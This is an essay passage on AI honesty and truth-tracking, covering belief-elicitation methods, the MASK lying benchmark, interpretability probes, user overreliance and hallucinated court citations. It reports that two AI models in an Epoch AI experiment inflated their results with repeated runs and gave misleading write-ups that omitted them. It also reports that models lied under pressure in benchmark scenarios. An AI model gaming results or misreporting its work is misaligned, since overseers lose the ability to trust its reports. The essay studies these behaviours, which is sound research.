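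Reasoning barely changed the Bullshit Index itself, which was 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini without it and 0.955 with it. Such high scores suggest almost complete indifference to truth, but they are inconsistent with the correlations printed beside them. The correlation beside the first score is −0.48, which would give an index of 0.52 by the paper's own formula. Every correlation in the table is ten times too large for the index next to it, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

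The choice of cases is a more serious problem. The scores cover only scenarios in which the model has been told of a defect, and they count any answer that discloses it as a "claim". If the model is sure of every defect, its beliefs hardly vary, so the correlation has little to measure. Keeping quiet about a defect is also different from denying it. The scores show that disclosure didn't vary with small differences in belief, which is much weaker evidence than would be needed to show indifference to truth.

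### Reading a belief off a model

The method depends on p, but nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. Liang and colleagues estimate p by asking the model a multiple-choice question and taking the probability it gives to the first token of its reply. They acknowledge that this may not capture all of the model's uncertainty. Reinforcement learning can distort these probabilities, as OpenAI found with GPT-4, so some of the change in the index after training may come from errors in measuring p. The shopping question also allows only "yes" or "no", even when the table doesn't contain the answer and the model should reply that it can't tell.

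A deeper problem is that the separate reply is also an output. If training taught a model to praise a product to researchers as well as to customers, its measured beliefs and its claims would rise together, and the index could stay low. A low score therefore shows that the two kinds of answer agree, which is good evidence of sincerity only if at least one of them reflects something more stable.

One remedy is to look at what else a belief should affect. Someone who thinks Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, and will also send a traveller looking for the capital to Paris. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) applies this idea by checking whether a model also answers questions about neighbouring facts correctly. *Beyond Belief* (2026) applies it to practical advice. A model rates a false claim on a seven-point scale and is then asked, in the next message, to help a named person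 in a situation where the claim matters. Graders check whether the advice relies on the claim, for instance by telling the person to pay a fee or go to the wrong place.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses separate questions to ask a model how likely its answer is to be correct and how defensible the answer is, which a single confidence score can conflate. A model told to make a falsehood credible might rate it as easy to defend but unlikely to be true, and only the rating of how likely it is to be true would be evidence of what the model believes.

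### Separating honesty from accuracy

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) object that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy. A model that repeats a misconception it believes fails these tests, and one that knows more facts passes more often without being any more honest. Their test compares a model's claims with its beliefs and separately scores whether those beliefs are true.

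In one test, researchers establish what a model believes by asking it a neutral question three times, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers are inconsistent, they treat the model as having no belief on the matter. They then put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, such as writing a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. A claim that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but a vague or evasive answer doesn't.

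Of the models tested in early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. None of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to lie more often (0.60). These models are now old, so the rates matter less than the finding that honesty can fall as the accuracy of a model's beliefs rises.

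To check that they were detecting lies, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched their verdict in 83.6 per cent of cases. The check is useful but not independent, because the model may answer the follow-up question and the neutral questions the same way for the same reason.

The benchmark's scenarios supply an intention to deceive, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model has one. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of scenario, including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and requests to write disinformation. A model that complies with these requests resembles a ghostwriter, and the liar may be the client who publishes the text. The case for saying the model lies is stronger in another kind of scenario, where hidden instructions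 give it the facts but encourage it to tell the user something false.

It is also unclear whether these lies show attention to the truth, as Frankfurt thought lies must, because the pressure is always to say something false. A model that would have obeyed just as readily if the requested statement had been true is more like Louise, the umbrella seller, who was bullshitting as well as lying. To test for this, researchers would have to vary the facts while keeping the pressure constant, as the shopping experiment did.

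The benchmark excludes ordinary guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so by these rules it had no belief about the date and couldn't have lied about it. That seems right as a judgment about lying, but it means that a model could repeatedly make up birthdays and still score well for honesty.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, without relying on its answers to questions about itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features is active by default and makes the model say that it lacks the information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress that default and let the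 model answer. When the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise, the default stays active and the model declines.

The researchers then artificially turned on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model fairly consistently replied that he plays chess. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had similarly found that strengthening a "known" feature made a model more likely to hallucinate about an invented athlete. Changing the features changed the answers, which shows that the model uses the information in them.

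They also suggest how some hallucinations arise. When Claude recognised a name but knew little else about the person, the "known" features could still suppress the refusal. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. The mechanism is something like a check on the model's own knowledge, but it responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the particular fact.

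When the same model worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see the intermediate step in the network. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Anthropic says Frankfurt would call this bullshitting. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted answer. A missing trace is weaker evidence than a visible one, because the method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even on short prompts. Still, the difference between these cases is evidence against any single verdict on whether a model tracks the truth, since it may do so in some calculations and not in others.

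Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that sorts statements into true and false using only the network's activity as the model reads them. If h is the list of numbers that represents a statement at one layer of the network, the probe learns a list of weights w and estimates the probability that the statement is true as

p(true) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h))

The product w·h multiplies each number in the activity h by its weight and adds the results. If one set of weights separates true statements from false ones in new examples, the activity contains information that correlates with truth.

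Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained such probes at every layer of four small models. On sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", probes in one of the models were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But probes from the early layers misclassified nearly all negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They seem to have detected a feature of the wording, because probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. The probes were less reliable when a statement required counting cities in a list or doing several steps of arithmetic. Telling the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed which probe weights worked.

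For simple, well-known facts, something inside a language model therefore distinguishes truth from falsehood. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that 100 internal features were enough to detect many hallucinated answers, and that some of these features corresponded to particular faults, such as altered numbers or confused names.

But a probe shows only that researchers can extract the information, not that the model uses it when it answers. Researchers also train probes on statements that people have labelled as true or false, so a probe may learn to recognise what is commonly said. Common opinion is right about the location of Paris, so a probe's success on such facts is poor evidence that it would work on an obscure birthday or a disputed medical claim, where users most need the model's answers to follow the truth.

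### When fact-checking gets in the way

The truth of a claim can also affect a model's answer when the question is about something else. If a user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", the right answer is yes, even if X is false. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a study in which Suzgun and colleagues put 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs to 24 models. Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6 per cent less likely. The newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent when the false belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that X".

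In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) argue that models answer the wrong question, judging whether a claim is true when they are asked about the speaker's belief. This is a better explanation than the one suggested by the title of the study discussed above, that models don't grasp the difference between believing something and its being true. Nguyen and Salim tested 10 models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. After "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones, but after "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points lower. When the models mainly reasoned about whether the claim was true, they got 25.1 per cent of the questions about false claims right, compared with 75.8 per cent when they reasoned in other ways.

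For false claims introduced by expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", a single instruction not to check the facts raised the models' accuracy from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent. An instruction to check them lowered it to 37.2 per cent. The models could evidently report a user's belief, but they tended to correct it instead. This is close to the opposite of Frankfurt's indifference to truth, though it can be just as unhelpful to a therapist who wants an accurate record of what a patient believes. The experiment used models whose weights anyone can download, and Nguyen and Salim note that the leading closed models may behave differently.

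### Misleading reports without false statements

Tests that compare single claims with single beliefs can't detect a report that misleads by omission. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe such reports from an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the models' methods with a recent human method that neither model had seen. At comparable training times, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no improvement.

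Both models reported results inflated by repeating almost identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their working notes show that both recognised the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

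Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". If so, a test that checked each sentence against the model's beliefs might find nothing wrong. The reports look like paltering, and the evidence of what the models held true is unusually good because the notes recorded it during the work. Intention is harder to establish, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating on purpose, were confused or behaved incoherently. Readers can decide whether to rely on the reports without settling that question, but they need to see the record of the failed and repeated runs.

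## What a reader can learn from a chatbot's answer

Epoch AI's researchers could read the models' working notes, but most people who use a chatbot see only its answer and have to decide from that whether to believe it. If the chatbot made a lucky guess at what PGGB stands for, reading it wouldn't give them knowledge. But many true answers aren't guesses. If a child asks a chatbot for the capital of France and reads "Paris", it would be odd to deny that the child now knows it. What separates such an answer from a lucky guess, and can a reader tell them apart?

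### A person's word and an instrument's reading

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus gives the example of a student who says they come from Vermont. Magnus believes the student, assuming that they know where they come from and are sincere. Philosophers commonly treat competence and sincerity as the conditions for trusting what someone says. Magnus thinks a chatbot meets neither condition, because knowledge requires belief, and sincerity requires a distinction between what one believes and what one says.

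Anyone who thinks that chatbots can assert things will dispute this, but even they may agree that a chatbot doesn't take responsibility for what it says. A person who tells someone a fact does, so the listener can complain if it turns out to be false. When the chatbot belongs to a company, the company may have to take that responsibility. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which the airline argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Customers benefit from being able to complain, but this doesn't turn their beliefs into knowledge.

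People can learn from an instrument even though it has no beliefs and makes no promises. Someone who reads 38.5 °C on a thermometer, for example, learns that they have a fever. Magnus similarly believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. Both are informative because they depend on the facts. Nobody can learn their temperature from a thermometer stuck at 38.5 °C, even if it happens to be right. The same is true of a lucky guess about PGGB, which is also right only by chance.

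Comparing a chatbot to an instrument has the advantage of not requiring the chatbot to have beliefs. But a thermometer measures one thing, within a range its maker has tested. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and its users can't easily tell which subjects it handles reliably. It also gives reasons for its answers, which can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Why the usual ways of judging a source fail

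People who find a claim online usually don't know its author personally, and they have learned ways to decide whether to believe it. Magnus discusses five of these ways and argues that chatbots undermine them all.

One option for a reader is to rely on an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of what people say but no independent model of the world they talk about. Magnus grants that a small language model trained only on games of Othello developed an internal representation of the board. But a chatbot's training text also includes the history of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play, and any of this may affect the move it suggests.

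This is now the weakest part of the argument, because a source can gain authority from a good record, however it works internally, and some models have done well on difficult factual tests. But those results apply only to the version and the kind of question tested. As Magnus points out, developers keep adjusting their chatbots, sometimes between major updates, so a user may not be using the version that was tested.

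People also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually pick up the language of a subject while learning its content. Language models can learn the language without the content, so an expert tone is much weaker evidence of expertise in a model than in a person.

Checking whether a claim is plausible works better, but only for rejecting answers. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a little-known idea in the philosophy of science. It replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows only the thesis's name can see that this is wrong. But the invented expansions of PGGB would have passed the same check. When little is at stake, a sincere person's word may be reason enough to believe a plausible claim. But Magnus argues that a chatbot may present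 a conjecture in the same form as a report.

Another method is to test a source on things one already knows and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. (Magnus calls this calibration, in a different sense from the match between confidence and accuracy.) When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis at the start of a conversation, it replied that it had no information. When Magnus first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, its answer could be pretty good, but it then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. A good answer on inductive risk would have encouraged a reader who knew that topic to trust the unreliable paragraphs on the thesis.

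Magnus explains that the method works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if a source became unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended. This may be less of a coincidence with a language model, because readers tend to know what many people have written about, and models are most reliable on facts that appear often in their training text. The model is therefore likely to be unreliable on the obscure details that the reader doesn't know.

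Finally, a reader can consult several sources and believe only what they agree on. Asking three times was enough to expose DeepSeek-V3's guesses about Adam Kalai's birthday, so Magnus is too pessimistic in thinking that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. Repeating a question wouldn't expose a mistake that a model makes every time, though. Magnus also wonders why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources would need the chatbot, but it may tell them which sources to look for.

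Magnus concludes that people shouldn't trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly, a requirement adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins. Magnus doesn't claim to have proved that nobody should trust one. The reason needn't be technical. Few people could explain how a digital thermometer works, but most could explain why they trust one, for example because its readings agree with those of other thermometers. A user who has seen a chatbot correctly answer many questions of the same kind has such a reason, but only for questions of that kind.

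### Epistemia

In 2025, Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues introduced the word "epistemia" for a condition in which the plausibility of a text takes the place of judging whether it is true. According to Cabitza and Colombo's *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a persuasive answer gives readers the impression that someone has already done the judging. They then feel that they know something without having done anything that would normally justify it.

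Quattrociocchi's group asked six language models and human judges, some of them experts, to rate the credibility of hundreds of news sites. Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* warns that apparent agreement between models and people may hide a deeper change, in which people, especially young people, leave the judging to the machine. A related study, discussed in Dumitrescu's newspaper column *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm* (2026), suggests that merely having access to a chatbot makes people less ready to say "I don't know".

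Epistemia differs from believing hallucinations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that it "persists even when outputs are accurate, calibrated, or behaviorally aligned". On this view, someone is still missing something even if they accept only true answers from a model that is nearly always right.

A reader who accepts a chatbot's correct answer without judging the evidence is probably missing something, but what they're missing may not be knowledge. A person who looks up the boiling point of ethanol in a printed table hasn't judged any evidence either, and most people would say that they now know the boiling point. They may not understand why ethanol boils at that temperature, and they couldn't defend the figure if someone questioned it. Epistemia seems a more convincing account of how people lose understanding and the habit of judging evidence than of how they fail to learn single facts.

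Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning but think it rests on an unfair comparison. Quattrociocchi and colleagues match human judgement with text generation in seven stages. For example, they pair perception with splitting text into tokens, and judgement with predicting the next token. They compare a human who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a model that has no search tools, users or organisation around it.

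People on their own also reason badly. Cabitza and Colombo mention that people take correlations for causes, express too much confidence and fail to suspend judgement when the evidence is weak. Human knowledge is often reliable because written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch these mistakes. Similar safeguards let astronomers learn from telescopes, which don't perceive anything, and librarians learn from databases, which have no memories. People control what goes into these instruments, check what comes out and answer for how they use them. Cabitza and Colombo would therefore ask which task people have given a language model and who checks the result.

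This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a program without beliefs can't contribute to knowledge. It is less reassuring about the way most people use chatbots. An observatory has procedures for catching a faulty reading, but a parent who asks a chatbot about a child's fever at midnight may have nothing to check the answer against, and the two theories give that parent much the same reason to worry.

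### When a reliable source is enough

A more optimistic view comes from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a well-known statement of it in 1979. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI systems in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They argue that these systems can yield justified outputs without understanding truth or having intentions, as long as they track the truth reliably. They also point out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone already depends on what others tell them.

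Reliabilism explains how the child learns from the chatbot that Paris is the capital of France. The child can't explain why the chatbot is reliable, but on this theory doesn't need to. Magnus's demand for an explanation would then be too strict as a condition of knowledge, though it might still be good advice for an adult.

Reliabilists have to decide which process's reliability matters. Even a single model is far more reliable on capitals than on obscure birthdays. Magnus argues that no single percentage can describe chatbots' reliability, since the figure changes with the model, the date, the topic and the wording of the prompt. A reliabilist can agree and assess each kind of question separately. But then a reader may gain knowledge from the first sentence of an answer and not from the second, although both look equally trustworthy.

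It is also hard to say how reliable a source has to be. Someone who holds one of 1,000 lottery tickets has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing, but most philosophers would say that they don't know they have lost until they hear the result. A high probability alone doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge. The ticket holder's belief doesn't depend on the draw, just as a reader's belief in a guessed birthday doesn't depend on the date of birth. The answer "Paris" does depend on the fact, because the model learned it from an enormous number of texts written by people who knew it. An answer that a model finds by searching can also depend on the fact, if the page is right and the model reports it correctly.

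A chatbot's true answer can give a reader knowledge if the model has learned the fact or looked it up, and wouldn't have given the same answer otherwise. Readers can rarely observe this directly. It would help if models sounded less sure when they were guessing.

### What tone could tell a reader

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are false. If it writes them all in the same confident tone, the tone doesn't help the reader find the false ones, and every answer has a 5 per cent chance of being false as far as the reader can tell. Now suppose it hedges, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", on 30 of the false answers and 95 of the true ones. The reader then knows that a hedged answer has a 24 per cent chance of being false, compared with about 2 per cent for an unhedged one.

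| | False | True | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| Not hedged | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |
| All answers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

An answer without a hedge is now less than half as likely to be false as before, and a hedged one is almost five times as likely. This is because the model hedges on 60 per cent of its false answers but only 10 per cent of its true ones. If it hedged on half of its true answers and half of its false ones, it would sound much more modest, but hedged and unhedged answers would each still be false 5 per cent of the time.

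Even the useful kind of hedging can lead readers to reject true answers. A reader who ignores all 125 hedged answers avoids 30 false beliefs but misses 95 true ones. Rejecting right answers is called underreliance, and it can do as much harm as believing wrong ones, for example if the answer was to see a doctor at once. A reader with time can instead check the hedged answers, which contain 60 per cent of the errors and take an eighth of the work of checking all 1,000.

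Answers given in the same tone can also be more reliable on some subjects than on others. Suppose the questions are harder and half of the 1,000 answers are false, but the model still hedges on 60 per cent of false answers and 10 per cent of true ones. It now leaves 650 answers unhedged, of which 200, or 31 per cent, are false. A reader who has learned from everyday questions to trust the model when it sounds sure would be badly misled.

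How well a chatbot's tone separates true answers from false ones can be measured by how often a randomly chosen true answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 50 per cent and a perfect one 100. The hedging in the table scores 75 per cent. The true answer sounds more confident in 54 per cent of pairs (0.9 × 0.6), and the two sound equally confident in another 42 per cent, which adds 21 points to the score.

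### How well readers judge answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this measure to compare people with models. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded the probability the model had assigned to each answer, but didn't show participants this number.

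In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and scored 59 or 60 per cent at separating right answers from wrong ones, only a little better than chance. The models' own probabilities scored between 75 and 78 per cent on the same task. The explanations mostly did not convey the information about likely mistakes that the probabilities contained.

The table illustrates a score of 59 per cent. A reader with that score who doubted 95 of the 950 true answers would doubt only 14 of the 50 false ones. Of the 891 answers the reader accepted, 36 would be false, or 4 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the reader had believed every answer.

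Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence about everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low. The models got only 50 to 63 per cent of these questions right, so anyone used to better answers would have overestimated them. The choice of questions is less able to explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, participants couldn't look anything up, and most lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects.

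In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed another 179 people explanations that varied in length and confidence. They produced these by telling the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People believed the hedged answers less. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong. They scored 54 per cent on this with long explanations and 57 per cent with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference too small to show that either was better.

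The model in this experiment hedged because it was told to, not because it was uncertain. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it said the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A model told to hedge may make up reasons for doubt as readily as it makes up facts.

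To find out what honest hedging would do, Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which an answer's tone happened to match the probability the model gave that answer. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. This is the best evidence that hedging can inform readers, though it comes from sorting existing results rather than from giving people a chatbot that hedged honestly.

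It didn't improve their decisions, however. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and they went along with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had nothing better to replace it with, and doubt is much more useful to a reader who can look something up.

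### Explanations, sources and manner

Chatbots rarely give an answer without supporting details, which might help a reader notice a mistake or might just make the answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity. The answers varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included clickable sources.

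Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones, which helped people tell the two apart. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that this is because sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Readers may not open the links, however.

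An explanation did help readers when it contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained statements that couldn't all be true, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Kim and colleagues used contradictions the models had produced naturally, so the three explanations may have been less convincing for other reasons as well. Readers also can't count on finding a contradiction when an answer is wrong, since the other nine explanations had none.

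Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment on choosing a car in which participants reported a more satisfying experience with a language model than with ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

A chatbot's manner also affects how readily people believe it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, however, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot that mixed hallucinations with correct answers, and found that politeness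 made them less susceptible to the hallucinations. These results don't contradict each other, because being polite is different from being conversational, but they make it risky to generalise about "human-like" chatbots.

### Users who argue with the chatbot

In real use, people can question an answer before accepting it. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded the clicks, typing and copying of 77 people as they worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to give false information and defend its errors. In one task, participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, and the chatbot recommended a wrong order. In another, they summarised a scientific article while the chatbot altered 11 details. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen with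 20 pieces of false information from the chatbot, such as wrong admission prices.

Participants who kept more of the false information in their final work tended to paste whole paragraphs without editing them, and to return to the chatbot for each small decision. Those who kept less tended to read the task carefully first. One of them described having an idea of what to write and then adapting the chatbot's text to it. Forming a view first may protect people from errors, but the study can't show this, because careful or knowledgeable participants might have formed a view first and also avoided more errors for other reasons. The researchers had also told participants to use the chatbot, and gave them only 15 minutes for each piece of work.

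One group of nine participants in the survival task doubted the chatbot's answers. They paused, typed and deleted, and raised their doubts with the chatbot itself, in follow-up questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They still tended to adopt its ranking. One participant who had argued with it wrote afterwards that "it convinced me".

This went worse in the experiment than it often would in practice, because a real model may admit a mistake when a user points it out. But models also give up correct answers when a user objects. If a chatbot does this and also sometimes defends its errors, the user can't learn much from its reaction about who was right.

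### Warnings

Many chatbots warn users that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments relevant to public-facing chatbots and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. They separate three things a warning might change: whether users suspect that an answer could be wrong, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. Most studies measure only the last, so it is often unclear at which point a warning failed.

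In one trial, Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students the standard warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" while they used the chatbot for diagnosis. These students took the chatbot's advice about as much as those who saw no warning. Spearing and colleagues told people in advance why AI was an unreliable source. This lowered their trust in AI generally but didn't reduce the influence of the particular false claims they then read.

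Bo and colleagues tested three measures with 400 people, who solved logic problems from a law-school entrance test and estimated numbers from images. One was a permanent disclaimer, another highlighted the words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and the third gave advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but people generally didn't get better at deciding when to rely on the model. In some conditions, they became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on it.

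A warning can reduce overreliance without making readers any better informed. Suppose it leads a reader of the thousand answers to reject one in five, without regard to which are false. The reader would reject about 10 of the false answers and 190 of the true ones, and 5 per cent of the answers they still believed would be false, as before. A study that counted only the false answers that readers accepted would report an improvement.

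By the same reasoning, a warning should work better if it identifies where errors are likely. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of when an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach promising but note that there is little evidence for it. None of the studies they reviewed tested whether users are more careful with riskier content, such as policy terms, than with safer content, such as general advice.

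Companies may also undo their own warnings. A company that posts a disclaimer often advertises its chatbot as reliable, which invites customers to assume that somebody has checked its answers.

### Right answers that don't get through

Overreliance isn't the only way to learn less than a chatbot could teach. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of ten medical situations and asked them to identify a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever resources they normally would. Blanchard and colleagues report the results:

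| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. The models were weaker than those of late 2026, but they did so well alone that a lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of the gap in identifying conditions. Some users may have left out important symptoms, so the model never gave the right answer. Others may have received the right answer but not used it. Only the second problem is underreliance, and the percentages don't separate the two.

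A general warning wouldn't help users describe their symptoms, and it might make them even less likely to accept a correct suggestion. The results also limit what a reader can infer from benchmark scores. Testing a model on its own measures whether it can produce the right answer, but a person who asks the same model for help may still not arrive at that answer.

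## False machine text in court filings, research papers and other records

A chatbot's mistake affects only one reader until that reader repeats it somewhere other people consult. Suppose a chatbot invents a research paper to support a claim, and a researcher cites it in a manuscript without looking it up. After a journal publishes the manuscript, a scholarly search engine lists the invented paper because somebody has cited it. Another author, or a chatbot with web search, finds the listing and cites the paper again. Anyone who then searches for the title to check the reference will find what looks like confirmation.

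*Beware of botshit* (Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer, 2024) calls false chatbot content "botshit" once a person uses it uncritically. A reference invented by a chatbot is a hallucination, and it becomes botshit when a researcher puts it in a manuscript. Unlike Frankfurt's bullshitter, the researcher may care about the truth and simply trust the chatbot too much. The term is useful because it identifies a step at which a person could have stopped the error, whatever the model does. But it covers only false content, so someone who copies ten references unchecked, nine of which happen to exist, has produced one piece of botshit, although they were equally careless about all ten.

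### Court filings

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court in 2023. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, such as "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

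The invented cases were caught because the other side tried to look them up. Courts are unusual in that every filing has an opponent with a reason to find fault with it.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected court cases involving AI hallucinations since April 2025. He had identified 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but he also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Nadia Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

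Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in the database on 12 October. It found 1,492, of which 885 came from people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. In 158 the database lists a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. These sums may include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Many of the remaining entries record only a warning or an order to explain.

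The largest sum was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. According to Vaquill, someone had deleted the fake cases from the filing but left in the statements of law they were cited to support. The court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a coverup. A later reader would have had no sign that the support for those statements had been removed.

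Other courts have treated concealment as worse than the original mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and said they might have received a lighter penalty if they had admitted the use of AI when they corrected their filing.

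It is hard to tell from the database how common the problem is. The total rose from 149 to 690 in about six months of 2025, but this may only mean that people were getting better at finding cases. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that better searching should also have turned up many cases from earlier years, and it hadn't. This argument is only partly convincing, because the database depends on what judges write. If a judge in 2023 didn't notice an invented case, searching won't find it now.

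In 2026 the number of cases fell. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Lawyers and judges have hardly become less alert to fake citations, so this fall is probably better evidence of a real change than the earlier rise was. Decisions that reach the database late may still raise the latest figures. Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

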